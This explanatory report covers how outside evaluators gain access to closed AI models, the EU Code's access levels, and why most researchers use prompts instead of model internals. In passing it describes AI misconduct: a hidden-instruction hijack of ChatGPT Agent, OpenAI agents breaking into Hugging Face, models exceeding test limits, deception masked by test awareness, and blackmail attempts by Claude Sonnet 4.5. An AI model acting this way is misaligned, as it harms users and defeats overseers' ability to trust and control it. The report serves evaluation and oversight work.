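In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, company laptops, office space and access to many of its internal systems. Few outsiders get this much access. Most use the public API, and some test models before release under an agreement with the developer. Regulators can demand access that a developer would not offer, but the deepest access documented so far has come from voluntary agreements.

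### From the public API to testing before release

Anyone with an account can use a public API, which returns text and sometimes log-probabilities or a summary of the reasoning. This access was enough for Kempf and colleagues to find that a preview version of Gemini used far more tables than the stable version.

Researcher programmes mostly make this access cheaper or earlier, not deeper. Accepted academics usually get free credits for the same API or an early look at a new model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), for example, OpenAI wrote that it had consulted outside experts by giving them early access to versions of o3.

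Outside researchers can test a model before release only if the developer invites them. OpenAI names the US and UK government institutes for AI testing and three independent organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. They received early *checkpoints* of o3 (copies of the model saved during training) and the final release candidates. Some testers also see text that customers can't. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR their most capable internal models with the raw chains of thought.

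These tests mostly measure behaviour. Apollo Research, which specialises in studying deception by AI systems, compared GPT-5.6 Sol with that model's pre-release checkpoints and earlier OpenAI models. Apollo's page *Scheming research* reports no evidence that the new model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming.

Behavioural tests can find serious flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the US institute, examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Early access helped CAISI understand how the system was built, and it later attacked the released version. It found two security holes that at first seemed impossible to exploit, then combined them with hidden instructions that hijacked the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have given an attacker control of the computer systems the agent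 could reach in that session. The weaknesses were in the product as a whole, so access to the model's activations would probably not have helped much.

### Structured access

Structured access lets outsiders run chosen operations on a model while the weights stay with the developer. An auditor who wants to test a probe on a closed model could send labelled texts to the developer's server. Software there would record the activations, train the probe and return only its AUROC, so the activations would stay with the developer. For a steering experiment, the server could compute the steering vector, add it to the model's activations and return only the replies.

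NDIF works on this principle with open-weight models. For closed models, the nearest documented cases concern the safety filters around the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the US and UK institutes several versions of these filters, along with filter scores, design details and known weaknesses. The scores let a tester see which rewording brought an attack closer to passing, whereas an ordinary user learns only whether a filter blocked a prompt.

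### Working inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators worked inside AI companies only for short periods. METR lists two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which evaluators attacked the systems that monitor the companies' own AI agents. Both found new vulnerabilities. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site in total. Because there was so much material, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered much worse than human researchers'.

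In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) explains that these evaluators could observe training and speak with staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic has kept the promise with one evaluator, METR. A Reuters report that NDTV published as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (2026) says METR's team can use roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessment staff. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may challenge these in public without revealing what they cover. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (2026) adds that Anthropic encourages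 its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

METR's access does not include customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. If "architecture" covers the number of layers and their width, METR probably cannot work with raw activations, because the length of a single activation vector reveals the width. It could still use tools that return words or scores. So even employee-level access may not let METR independently check Anthropic's work on internals, which outsiders currently cannot do.

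Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report on these terms. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

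OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table summarises the terms, mainly as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | Task | Access | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, some researchers | Six people for four months; information from staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
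| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | One training run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests, their results, safety documents | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |
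| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Signals from inside the model during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Mowshowitz concludes that these terms give the assessors far less access than employees have. The assessors can't see Slack, where staff discuss their work, and OpenAI limits whom they can speak to. None of the four tasks is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. But he welcomes the agreements as a first step. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, makes similar criticisms and notes that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property.

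Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI is the closest to outside white-box work on a closed model. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* (2026), reports that Goodfire's researchers will analyse the model's internal computations during training to find problems that ordinary monitoring may miss. But the work is closer to consulting than to an audit, because Goodfire sells this technology to AI developers and reports mainly to its customer. OpenAI had also discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

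Anthropic's arrangements raise similar questions. It pays Faculty directly for an evaluation. Faculty is part of the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Access to staff doesn't help outside researchers much if staff are afraid to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* (2026) reports that one says his managers told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, and another that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI says that all three mishandled sensitive information and that they were not dismissed for raising safety concerns.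 Whichever account is right, employees now have a reason to be cautious with the new assessors.

### What regulators can demand

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a risk to the EU as a whole. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, so outside researchers could gain access this way. The Commission can request access through an API or by further technical means, including source code. "Technical means" is broad enough to cover activations and gradients, though the article doesn't mention them. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

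US authorities have acted after incidents. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of the industry, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Such proceedings can force a company to hand over documents and testify, but they are poorly suited to running experiments on a model, and a researcher would take part only as an expert for one side.

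The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September is voluntary and creates no right of access. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes it as encouraging companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" and notes that the evaluators' funding and level of access are still unsettled.

### Three access levels and the EU Code of Practice

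The EU also has a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. It requires them to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't spell out what that means. Charnock and colleagues proposed an interpretation in January 2026. They describe access along three separate dimensions:

- Model access is what the evaluator can do with the model, from sending prompts to computing gradients.
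- Information covers training data, deployment settings, the developer's own test results and its safeguards. For training data, a minimal disclosure lists the topics that the developer excluded. A comprehensive one gives the exact composition of the dataset and lets evaluators search it.
- Time is the length of the evaluation.

One dimension of access can affect the value of another. An evaluator with a week can't use hundreds of pages of internal reports. Log-probabilities can partly make up for a short evaluation, because they reduce the number of samples needed. But a *backdoor*, a harmful behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off, may stay hidden from someone who can only prompt the model, even if they also have the full training data and plenty of documentation.

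Charnock and colleagues combine the dimensions into three levels. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model access | Prompts before release, training checkpoints, a version without refusal training, raw chain of thought, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, control of sampling, log-probabilities, filter responses | Activations, gradients, logits, fine-tuning towards any chosen objective, direct access to filters |
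| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, statements about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | Tool and sampling settings, methods of internal tests | Composition of datasets, design of agent software, full internal reports, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

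Charnock and colleagues label AL1 black-box, although it goes far beyond a public API. They label AL2 grey-box, but it doesn't include activations, which first appear at AL3. Some of what AL2 adds is hardly new. They show that developers can provide fine-tuning and log-probabilities by citing OpenAI features from 2023 that ordinary customers could use and that OpenAI has since restricted.

The Code considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had at most a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, who give the period as less than a week in a footnote and one week elsewhere. That is at most about a quarter of the recommended time, so the evaluation fell short even of AL1. Apollo was also concerned that the model might have deceived less partly because it was aware of being tested. Anthropic has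 studied this problem in later models by suppressing their internal representation of being tested. Outside researchers would need AL3 access to do the same.

Charnock and colleagues matched the levels to the Code using their own, unofficial interpretation. They base AL1 on current practice and on several passages of the Code, such as one on monitoring after release that gives external evaluators the chain of thought and the model version with the fewest safeguards. They put white-box access under "more innovative" because, when they wrote, nobody had piloted it with external evaluators on a closed model. They read the Code as allowing, but not requiring, developers to provide activations to reduce the risk of missing an ability or deliberate underperformance. They also warn that following "best practice" or the "state of the art" does not guarantee compliance.

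Two other documents are just as unspecific about how much access evaluators should get. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for external evaluations. As Charnock and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are testing. The standard also recommends giving them the system prompt, information about training, internal test results and known vulnerabilities. An evaluator could use AEF-1 to argue for access to activations, but only by showing that the question requires them. The Frontier Model Forum, a joint body of the developers, writes that developers may involve outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, which leaves the decision to the companies.

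Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits that cover the whole company as well as the model. They want auditors to have secure access to model internals, training processes, staff, and records of how the company uses its computing power. Their four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit justifies, whereas AL1 to AL3 describe what the evaluator receives. AAL-1 is the best current practice. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, relies less on the company's own statements. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally possible.

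They also recommend that a non-profit body with government-approved standards supervise the auditors, and that audit findings expire once the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example because the model has changed. The paper's many co-authors include employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for audits, but the proposals would restrict auditors as well as developers.

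### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

All these proposals assume that auditors need more than prompts. Casper and colleagues made the general case for this in 2024, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An audit should tell people how a system will behave on inputs that nobody has tried. The number of possible prompts is so large that a sample of them leaves most of the system's behaviour unexamined.
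2. Outputs alone don't show which part of a system produced them. A refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and an attacker may find a way around the filter.
3. Methods that use gradients, activations or fine-tuning find failures that prompts miss, or find them with less effort.
4. Auditors also need information about data, training and internal tests to know where to look and how to interpret what they find.
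5. Developers can provide all of this without giving the weights away.

They conclude that rigorous audits require white-box access and outside-the-box information.

The first premise is true, but white-box methods don't remove the problem. A gradient search covers more inputs than a person writing prompts, yet no current method can prove that a large language model has no harmful behaviour. White-box methods mainly make negative results stronger evidence. An auditor who can edit activations and fine-tune a model but still fails to bring out a dangerous ability has better evidence of safety than one who fails with prompts alone. The second premise supports only AL1, since an auditor who can switch the filters off can tell a filter's refusal from the model's without access to internals.

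The third premise is the most disputed. Charnock and colleagues cite several experiments on open-weight models in which changing activations or weights revealed abilities that prompts had missed. But in AuditBench the best tools for finding planted behaviours used only text, although they needed more control over the model than ordinary chat access gives. The evidence therefore supports giving auditors much more access than the public API provides. Whether they also need activations depends on what they are testing for. The case for activations is stronger when checking for deliberate underperformance than when testing whether a model can write malicious code.

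### Objections and safeguards

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because the findings might reveal trade secrets. Evaluators who work for several developers could also unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another.

The usual protection is a contract and limits on who sees what. In a *clean team* arrangement, a few auditors examine the most sensitive material, often on site, and pass only their conclusions to the rest. Brundage and colleagues recommend this and suggest having an AI system summarise documents that are too sensitive to share. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only a few people within METR can see. Evaluators can still be attacked. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen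 one of its API keys and later probed its systems. The key was for public models, and METR believes no sensitive information was exposed in either incident.

Stolen weights would be worse than a leaked document. Structured access reduces the risk of theft by keeping the weights on the developer's servers, but doesn't eliminate it. Carlini and colleagues recovered a model's whole output matrix from an API that returned only a few log-probabilities, and activations or gradients would reveal more per call. The interface therefore has to restrict which operations users can run and what it returns. Returning only a probe's AUROC, for example, is much safer than returning the activation vectors.

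A *secure enclave* goes further by protecting both sides. It is an isolated part of a processor whose contents even the owner of the computer can't read. The evaluation would work as follows:

1. The enclave proves cryptographically which program it is running.
2. The developer checks the proof and sends in the encrypted weights.
3. The evaluator does the same with the test questions.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the results that both have agreed on.

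The developer doesn't see the questions, so it can't train the model to answer them, and the evaluator doesn't see the weights. A *zero-knowledge proof* would let a developer prove that a stated model produced a result without revealing the model. Charnock and colleagues say such tools must handle large computations more efficiently before developers can rely on them at scale. Enclaves, for example, still require all parties to be online at the same time.

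The safeguards documented with the largest closed models are ordinary measures such as special API accounts for unreleased models, company laptops, on-site work, staff who accompany the evaluators, and agreed redactions. Researchers have tested remote operations on activations mainly on open-weight models, through NDIF.

Supporting an evaluator also takes staff time, often just before a release, when a developer has little to spare. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one contact person and using a standard such as AEF-1 so that the two sides don't have to negotiate every term. Longer engagements may help, since a team that stays for months only has to learn the developer's systems once.

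Testing can itself cause harm. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that two outside testers had incidents in which models went beyond the intended limits of a test. Such evaluations sometimes use models with lowered safeguards to measure their full ability. An evaluator who asks for a model without safeguards should therefore show that the test environment can contain it.

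### What to put in an access request

The auditor from the sycophancy example could ask a developer for access to find out whether a model's representation of a user's politics changes its answers. A request of this kind should settle five things:

- The question. OpenAI's *Trustworthy third party evaluations foundations* advises evaluators to say exactly what claim a test is designed to check and what evidence there is that the result is valid. The auditor could write: "Adding the difference between conservative and liberal users at one layer changes the model's answers more than a random vector of the same length does." The request should also say which result would count against the claim.

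- The least access that can answer it. The auditor can measure the difference in answers through the public API and should do that before asking for anything else. For the test of the cause, structured access is enough, and the auditor doesn't need to see the weights, the activations or the number of layers. If the developer offers only text, the auditor should drop the claim about the representation and report the difference in behaviour.

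- Duration. The EU Code's 20 business days are a reasonable starting point, counted from the day the access works. The auditor also needs the same version of the model throughout, and for some time afterwards so that somebody can repeat the test.

- Logging. The developer will want a record of every operation to detect misuse. The auditor needs a separate record of the model version, prompts, edits and settings to be able to defend the results. They should agree on who may read the developer's logs, because a developer that trains on the test questions makes them useless for later models.

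- The right to publish. METR's agreement with Anthropic is a good model, since the developer can remove only certain kinds of information and the evaluator can object publicly. The report should also state who paid for the work, what the developer refused to provide, and which conclusions depend on evidence that readers can't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) tries to mark such conclusions individually. If the developer insists on approving the text, the auditor should at least secure the right to say so.

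## Why most work is done with prompts

Few people who use closed models ask the developer for access to the internals; most just write a prompt and read the reply. Many people who use open-weight models do the same, although they could record the activations, so lack of access can't be the only reason people rely on prompts. Hardware, time, habit and the good results that prompts often give may also matter.

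### How common prompt-only work is

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that build AI agents for real users and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described a system in use or in a pilot phase (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2026). Of the 20 teams, 14 used models without fine-tuning them. Five fine-tuned a model on examples, three of them only for some clients, and one used reinforcement learning. In the survey, 79% wrote their prompts by hand, often with help from a language model, and only 9% used software that optimises prompts.

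These results concern changes to the weights, not the use of activations. A team can run a probe or add a steering vector without changing the weights, but few of these teams could have, because 17 of the 20 used closed models, whose APIs return no activations. The sample also isn't representative, because Pan and colleagues started from their own professional contacts, and most of the teams they interviewed are in the Americas.

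*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) has the largest count of research papers that use language models. Dunivin used software to search 21 million articles and found 157,446, published between January 2023 and June 2026, that used a language model rather than just mentioning one. Among papers that used a single family of models, the share using GPT fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. The table shows how many papers from that half-year used at least one mainly open-weight family. The last row is the sum of the other two.

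| Papers, January to June 2026 | Total | With an open-weight family | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model family | 16,125 | 7,097 | 44.0% |
| Several families | 29,000 | 25,291 | 87.2% |
| All | 45,125 | 32,388 | 71.8% |

Almost three-quarters of these papers used a model whose weights could probably have been downloaded. Some will have used it through a hosting company's API instead, which usually gives no access to activations.

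Openness may not be why researchers chose open-weight models. Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of papers with an author at a Chinese institution used Chinese open-weight models, compared with 9.2% of papers with no link to China. If openness were the reason, the first group should also have used other open-weight models more often, but it used them slightly less often (15.0% against 18.5%).

*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider group of models, including ones for images, biology and speech as well as language. In 2024, 1.1% of all scientific publications used one of these models unchanged and 0.3% customised one, for example by fine-tuning. Image models accounted for 62% of all use. Since 2019, 78% of the models scientists adopted have been open, although use of closed models grew much faster between 2020 and 2023.

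None of these studies counts the use of activations, and there seems to be no survey that asks users of language models about it. The nearest evidence is from *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which searched for work on interpretability among the 1,978 papers accepted in 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. It found 108 papers and classed 26.8% of those it analysed as mechanistic interpretability, which is at most 29 papers, or 1.5% of the conference. The true share of papers that use activations is probably higher, because the search looked for words such as "interpretable" in the abstract, and a paper on steering might not contain them. Even if the share were five times as high, more than nine papers in ten would not use activations.

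### The strongest models are closed

The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed generally tried the most powerful models they could get and kept the one that did best on their task. Ten teams named Claude or GPT models. Price rarely deterred them, because running the model cost little compared with paying the doctors or senior engineers whose time it saved. The three teams that used open-weight models had special reasons, such as a very large volume of requests or rules against sharing data.

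How much capability a user gives up by choosing an open-weight model depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer estimates for single skills, where the lags are longer: six to seven months for cyber tasks and about seven for reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

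These estimates may still be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones suggest. If that held for Epoch's index, the four-month gap would be nearly eight months. The post also warns that the gap could be overstated, because companies that host open-weight models may run them at lower quality.

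Measuring the gap between open-weight and closed models in months can also make it seem smaller than it is. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used there, while the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

Open-weight models' lag of four to eight months is a good reason to build a product on a closed model if a competitor will do so. It is a weaker reason when the task's difficulty is fixed. The interviewed teams were using models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, which score 147 and 145 on Epoch's index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 152. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that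 made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. A team whose agent worked well enough in 2025 could therefore probably run it on an open-weight model now.

Scientists seldom need frontier models. Trišović and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of the models scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters, and that the average model built that year was 6.9 times as large as the average model scientists adopted. Many of these were image models, so the figures for language models alone would be less extreme. Still, the quality of closed models explains companies' choices much better than researchers' choices.

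The short lag, however, applies to the largest open-weight models, and reading the activations of a model with a trillion parameters takes 8 to 16 data-centre GPUs. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80 GB GPU at 4 bits per weight, but it scores 141, slightly below OpenAI's o3-mini from January 2025. Open-weight models also cannot replace a closed model when the research is about that particular model, as in an audit of Claude.

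### Hardware, speed and moving to a new model

Prompting a model takes only an account and a laptop, while studying its activations takes a GPU that can hold the model, and some methods need much more. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey of methods that describe a model's components in words, identifies the cost of training sparse autoencoders, and of the API calls that label their features, as a barrier for universities.

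Lack of hardware is a poor explanation for why researchers use prompts instead of the simpler methods that need access to a model's internals. A good consumer graphics card can run a model with 8 billion parameters, researchers with a US affiliation can use larger models for free through NDIF, and renting two GPUs for an afternoon costs less than a textbook. That is enough to train a probe or compute a difference-in-means vector.

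Speed probably matters more. People can test a prompt within seconds and see from the reply whether it worked. To test an idea about activations, they have to choose a layer and a token position, record the vectors and fit something to them before seeing any result. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods why they chose them. The most common reasons were that a method was easy to implement or well documented (52.9%) and that it was popular (47.1%). Only 29.4% mentioned rigorous research behind it. If people who want explanations choose methods for convenience, people who only want a task done will surely do so too.

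Anyone can also read a reply, whereas a manager or a client can't interpret a vector of 8,192 numbers. In the same survey, 44.1% had trouble explaining their results to end users. Methods that describe activations in ordinary language, such as the logit lens, are reducing this difference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, devotes a section to them and calls them particularly accessible. But an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about activations, may invent its answer, and checking that answer requires the kind of expertise the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

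Prompts are also easier to move from one model to another. The same text works as input to Claude, GPT and Llama, while a probe trained on Llama 3.3 70B can't take activations from a model whose vectors have a different length. The interviewed teams gave a similar reason for avoiding fine-tuning. They would have to repeat it, at some cost, whenever the developer replaced the model.

However, a prompt that runs on a new model may not work as well there. Pan and colleagues report that prompts, tests and surrounding software become tied to the behaviour of one model, and that an upgrade can break a working agent. Some teams therefore keep the old model running alongside the new one. A probe needs refitting after an upgrade, but the labelled examples remain usable, so most of the work is in retesting it. Careful users retest their prompts too, so prompts save them less effort than they save people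 who skip the tests.

### Training to follow instructions, and better scores

Developers train chat models to follow prompts, but not to respond sensibly when somebody adds a vector to layer 20. Two of the interviewed teams said outright that the models already met their needs without further training. Prompting's advantage seems to grow with model size, since on AxBench the score for prompting rose by half from the smaller model to the larger one while the steering scores barely changed.

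Prompting also does well in other comparisons. In AuditBench, the best tools for finding a hidden behaviour used only text. The main exceptions are monitoring heavy traffic with little compute, some tests for sabotage, and comparing a narrowly fine-tuned model with its original. Prompts are usually the right choice, and the published results would usually lead a researcher to choose them.

These results support using prompts, but they may not explain why most people do. Most of the comparisons date from 2025 and 2026, when prompting was already the normal way to use a language model, and the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues suggests that few people choose a method by looking up the research. The results are also weak evidence about tasks for which nobody has tried using internals.

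### Missing demand or missing infrastructure

Yu and colleagues, who built the recording library DMI-Lib, reject the idea that most users don't want internals. They write that practitioners routinely need richer signals from their models, and blame the low use of internal states on infrastructure that "was never designed to support it".

As evidence, Yu and colleagues list ways engineers have used activations, including probes that monitor conversations, detectors for invented facts, steering, and speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation. The list doesn't show how many users want to do these things. Yu and colleagues also have an interest in the answer, since their DMI-Lib is the kind of infrastructure they say is missing.

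We can test this claim on small models, because the software for reading their activations already exists. In Hugging Face's transformers library, one setting returns the residual stream after every layer. If software were the main obstacle, papers on small open-weight models would often use activations. The figures from ACL suggest that this is still rare, even though most papers that use language models now include an open-weight one.

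The claim is more convincing for live products. In tests by Yu and colleagues, ordinary hooks slowed the model by at least a third, and few companies would accept that for a signal of uncertain value. Companies that found a use that saves money have built the infrastructure themselves. Google and Anthropic developed probes because checking every message with a second language model is expensive, and vLLM can export hidden states largely because speculative decoding needs them.

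In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 38.2% of respondents had trouble fitting explanation methods into their workflow, which better software could ease. But 44.1% didn't know how to check whether an explanation was any good, and a faster way to record activations wouldn't help with that.

Users seem to want results rather than activations themselves. When Pan and colleagues asked practitioners for their top priority in development, 38% chose technical performance, which includes reliability. A probe that caught an agent's mistakes might well meet that need. But the team would have to know that such probes exist, run a model whose activations it can read, and find a week or two to build one.

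### One study done both ways

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each and wants to know which describe a safety incident. An API charges $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, and a data-centre GPU costs $3 an hour. These prices and the estimates of working days below are round assumptions. The estimates are for someone who can program but has never used hooks.

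With a prompt, processing the documents costs $10, including a 100-token instruction with each one costs another $1, and the one-word answers cost about 25 cents. The researcher then labels 500 documents by hand to measure how often the model is right, which takes about a working day at a minute each.

For the probe, the researcher rents two 80 GB GPUs and runs Llama 3.3 70B. At 5,000 tokens per second, one pass over all the documents takes 33 minutes. Renting the GPUs for 20 hours, to allow for setup, failed attempts and new test texts, costs $120. Saving one averaged vector per document for each of the 80 layers takes only 13 GB, so the researcher can train the probe on a laptop. The probe also needs labelled examples, and the cheapest way to get 10,000 of them is to prompt a model, so the researcher has to carry out the whole prompting method before training the probe.

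| Step | Prompt | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write a prompt and run it on the documents | 1 day, $11 | 1 day, $11 |
| Label 500 documents by hand | 1 day | 1 day |
| Set up the GPUs, write and check hooks, record activations | | 2 days, $120 |
| Choose the layer and pooling, train the probe | | 1 day |
| Test on longer texts, other topics and changes of a single word | | 3 days |
| Total | 2 days, $11 | 8 days, $131 |

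Computing is cheap either way, so the probe's main cost is the six extra days of work. If a working day costs $400, those days cost $2,400, twenty times the GPU bill. For a single set of 10,000 documents, the probe would be worth building only if it were much more accurate than the prompted model, and a probe trained on a prompted model's labels usually won't be.

The order reverses when the documents keep coming. Each further document costs about $0.0011 with the prompt. With the probe it costs almost nothing, provided that the organisation already runs Llama 3.3 70B on these documents for another purpose. The extra $2,520 for building the probe then pays for itself after

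$2,520 / $0.0011 ≈ 2.3 million documents

A company that handles a million documents a day would reach this point on the third day, while most research projects never would. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change in the assumptions | Documents needed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.3 million |
| The researcher's time costs nothing | 110,000 |
| The prompted model also writes 500 tokens of reasoning, at Claude Fable 5.2's output price | 120,000 |
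| The organisation has to rent GPUs to run Llama on every document | 3.3 million |

The last row is misleading by itself. An organisation that rents GPUs to process every document could also prompt Llama on them, and the probe would then save little more than the 100 tokens of instructions. Most of the saving over the API would come from renting the hardware rather than from reading activations.

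The calculation also doesn't account for what the researcher learns from the first probe. A second probe on the same model might take three or four days instead of eight, because the hooks already work and the researcher knows which layers to try. This favours groups that build many probes, such as a developer's safety team. It also means that the eight days overstate the work needed for the first probe alone, since later probes reuse some of it.

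### What prompt-only work costs

Prompting takes little work partly because its users leave some sources of error unmeasured. The most familiar is sensitivity to wording. In *A Methodological Framework for LLM-Based Mining of Software Repositories*, De Martino, Castaño and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 papers and surveyed 22 researchers in software repository mining, the extraction of information from code changes and bug reports. They describe work in this field as increasingly driven by prompt design, and cite a study in which small changes to the instruction significantly altered ChatGPT's decisions when it screened articles for a literature review.

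The size of the effect varies widely. In the injection experiments on a Qwen model, explaining introspection in the prompt raised sensitivity from under 1% to nearly 40%. Adding an explanation is a bigger change than an ordinary rewording, which should matter less. But a researcher who had tried only the prompt without the explanation would have reported that the model detects almost no injections.

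Drawing more samples doesn't reduce this error. Suppose five reasonable wordings of a question get "yes" in 22%, 27%, 30%, 36% and 45% of replies, with 1,000 samples each. The standard error of each figure is about 1.5 percentage points, yet the figures differ by up to 23 points. A paper that reports only the third wording gives a precise estimate for that wording, which isn't what its readers care about. Running several wordings and reporting the range costs a few dollars more. Probes can be affected too, since they can react to a single word in the text.

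A second weakness is that closed models change. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test that asked models whether a number is prime. Scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. The difference may reflect a change in how the models answered more than in their mathematical ability, but either way, a study's findings about the March version would have been wrong about the June one. Both versions of GPT-3.5 are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

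Michaelov and colleagues also point out that a chat service is more than a language model. It may add a hidden system prompt, filter the output, search the web or pass a calculation to another program. If the service does well at arithmetic, an outsider can't tell whether the model or a calculator produced the answers. They conclude that researchers can't reliably evaluate or compare language models using closed models as providers offer them today, though they could in principle if providers kept fixed versions available and disclosed or removed the other components.

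This advice is too strict for some purposes. A company choosing between two services wants to know how each whole service performs, including its calculator, and will test again after an update. But the advice is sound for a paper meant to last. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) similarly tells social scientists to start with small, open models and to validate them. A researcher can follow this advice and still work only with prompts, because saving a copy of the weights fixes the version even if no one records activations.

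Michaelov and colleagues see no problem with using closed models to show that something is possible, since a single example proves it. They also accept closed models for producing solutions that people can check themselves, such as mathematical proofs, whose validity doesn't depend on which model wrote them.

The third weakness, which remains even with a fixed version, is that prompt experiments don't show which internal representation carried an effect. They can show that a change in the text caused a change in the answers. For example, if a researcher adds a hint to a random half of the questions and the answers to that half shift, the hint caused the shift.

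Testing with prompts alone can hide why a model behaves well, as Anthropic's blackmail test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows. A researcher limited to prompts could only have rewritten the scenario to make it more believable, which would also have changed the story the model was reacting to. Anthropic's researchers instead kept the text the same and edited the model's internals, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Even allowing for side effects of the edit, the original result of zero was not good evidence that the model would behave well outside a test. Prompts alone could not have shown how much that result depended on the model's suspicion that it was being tested.
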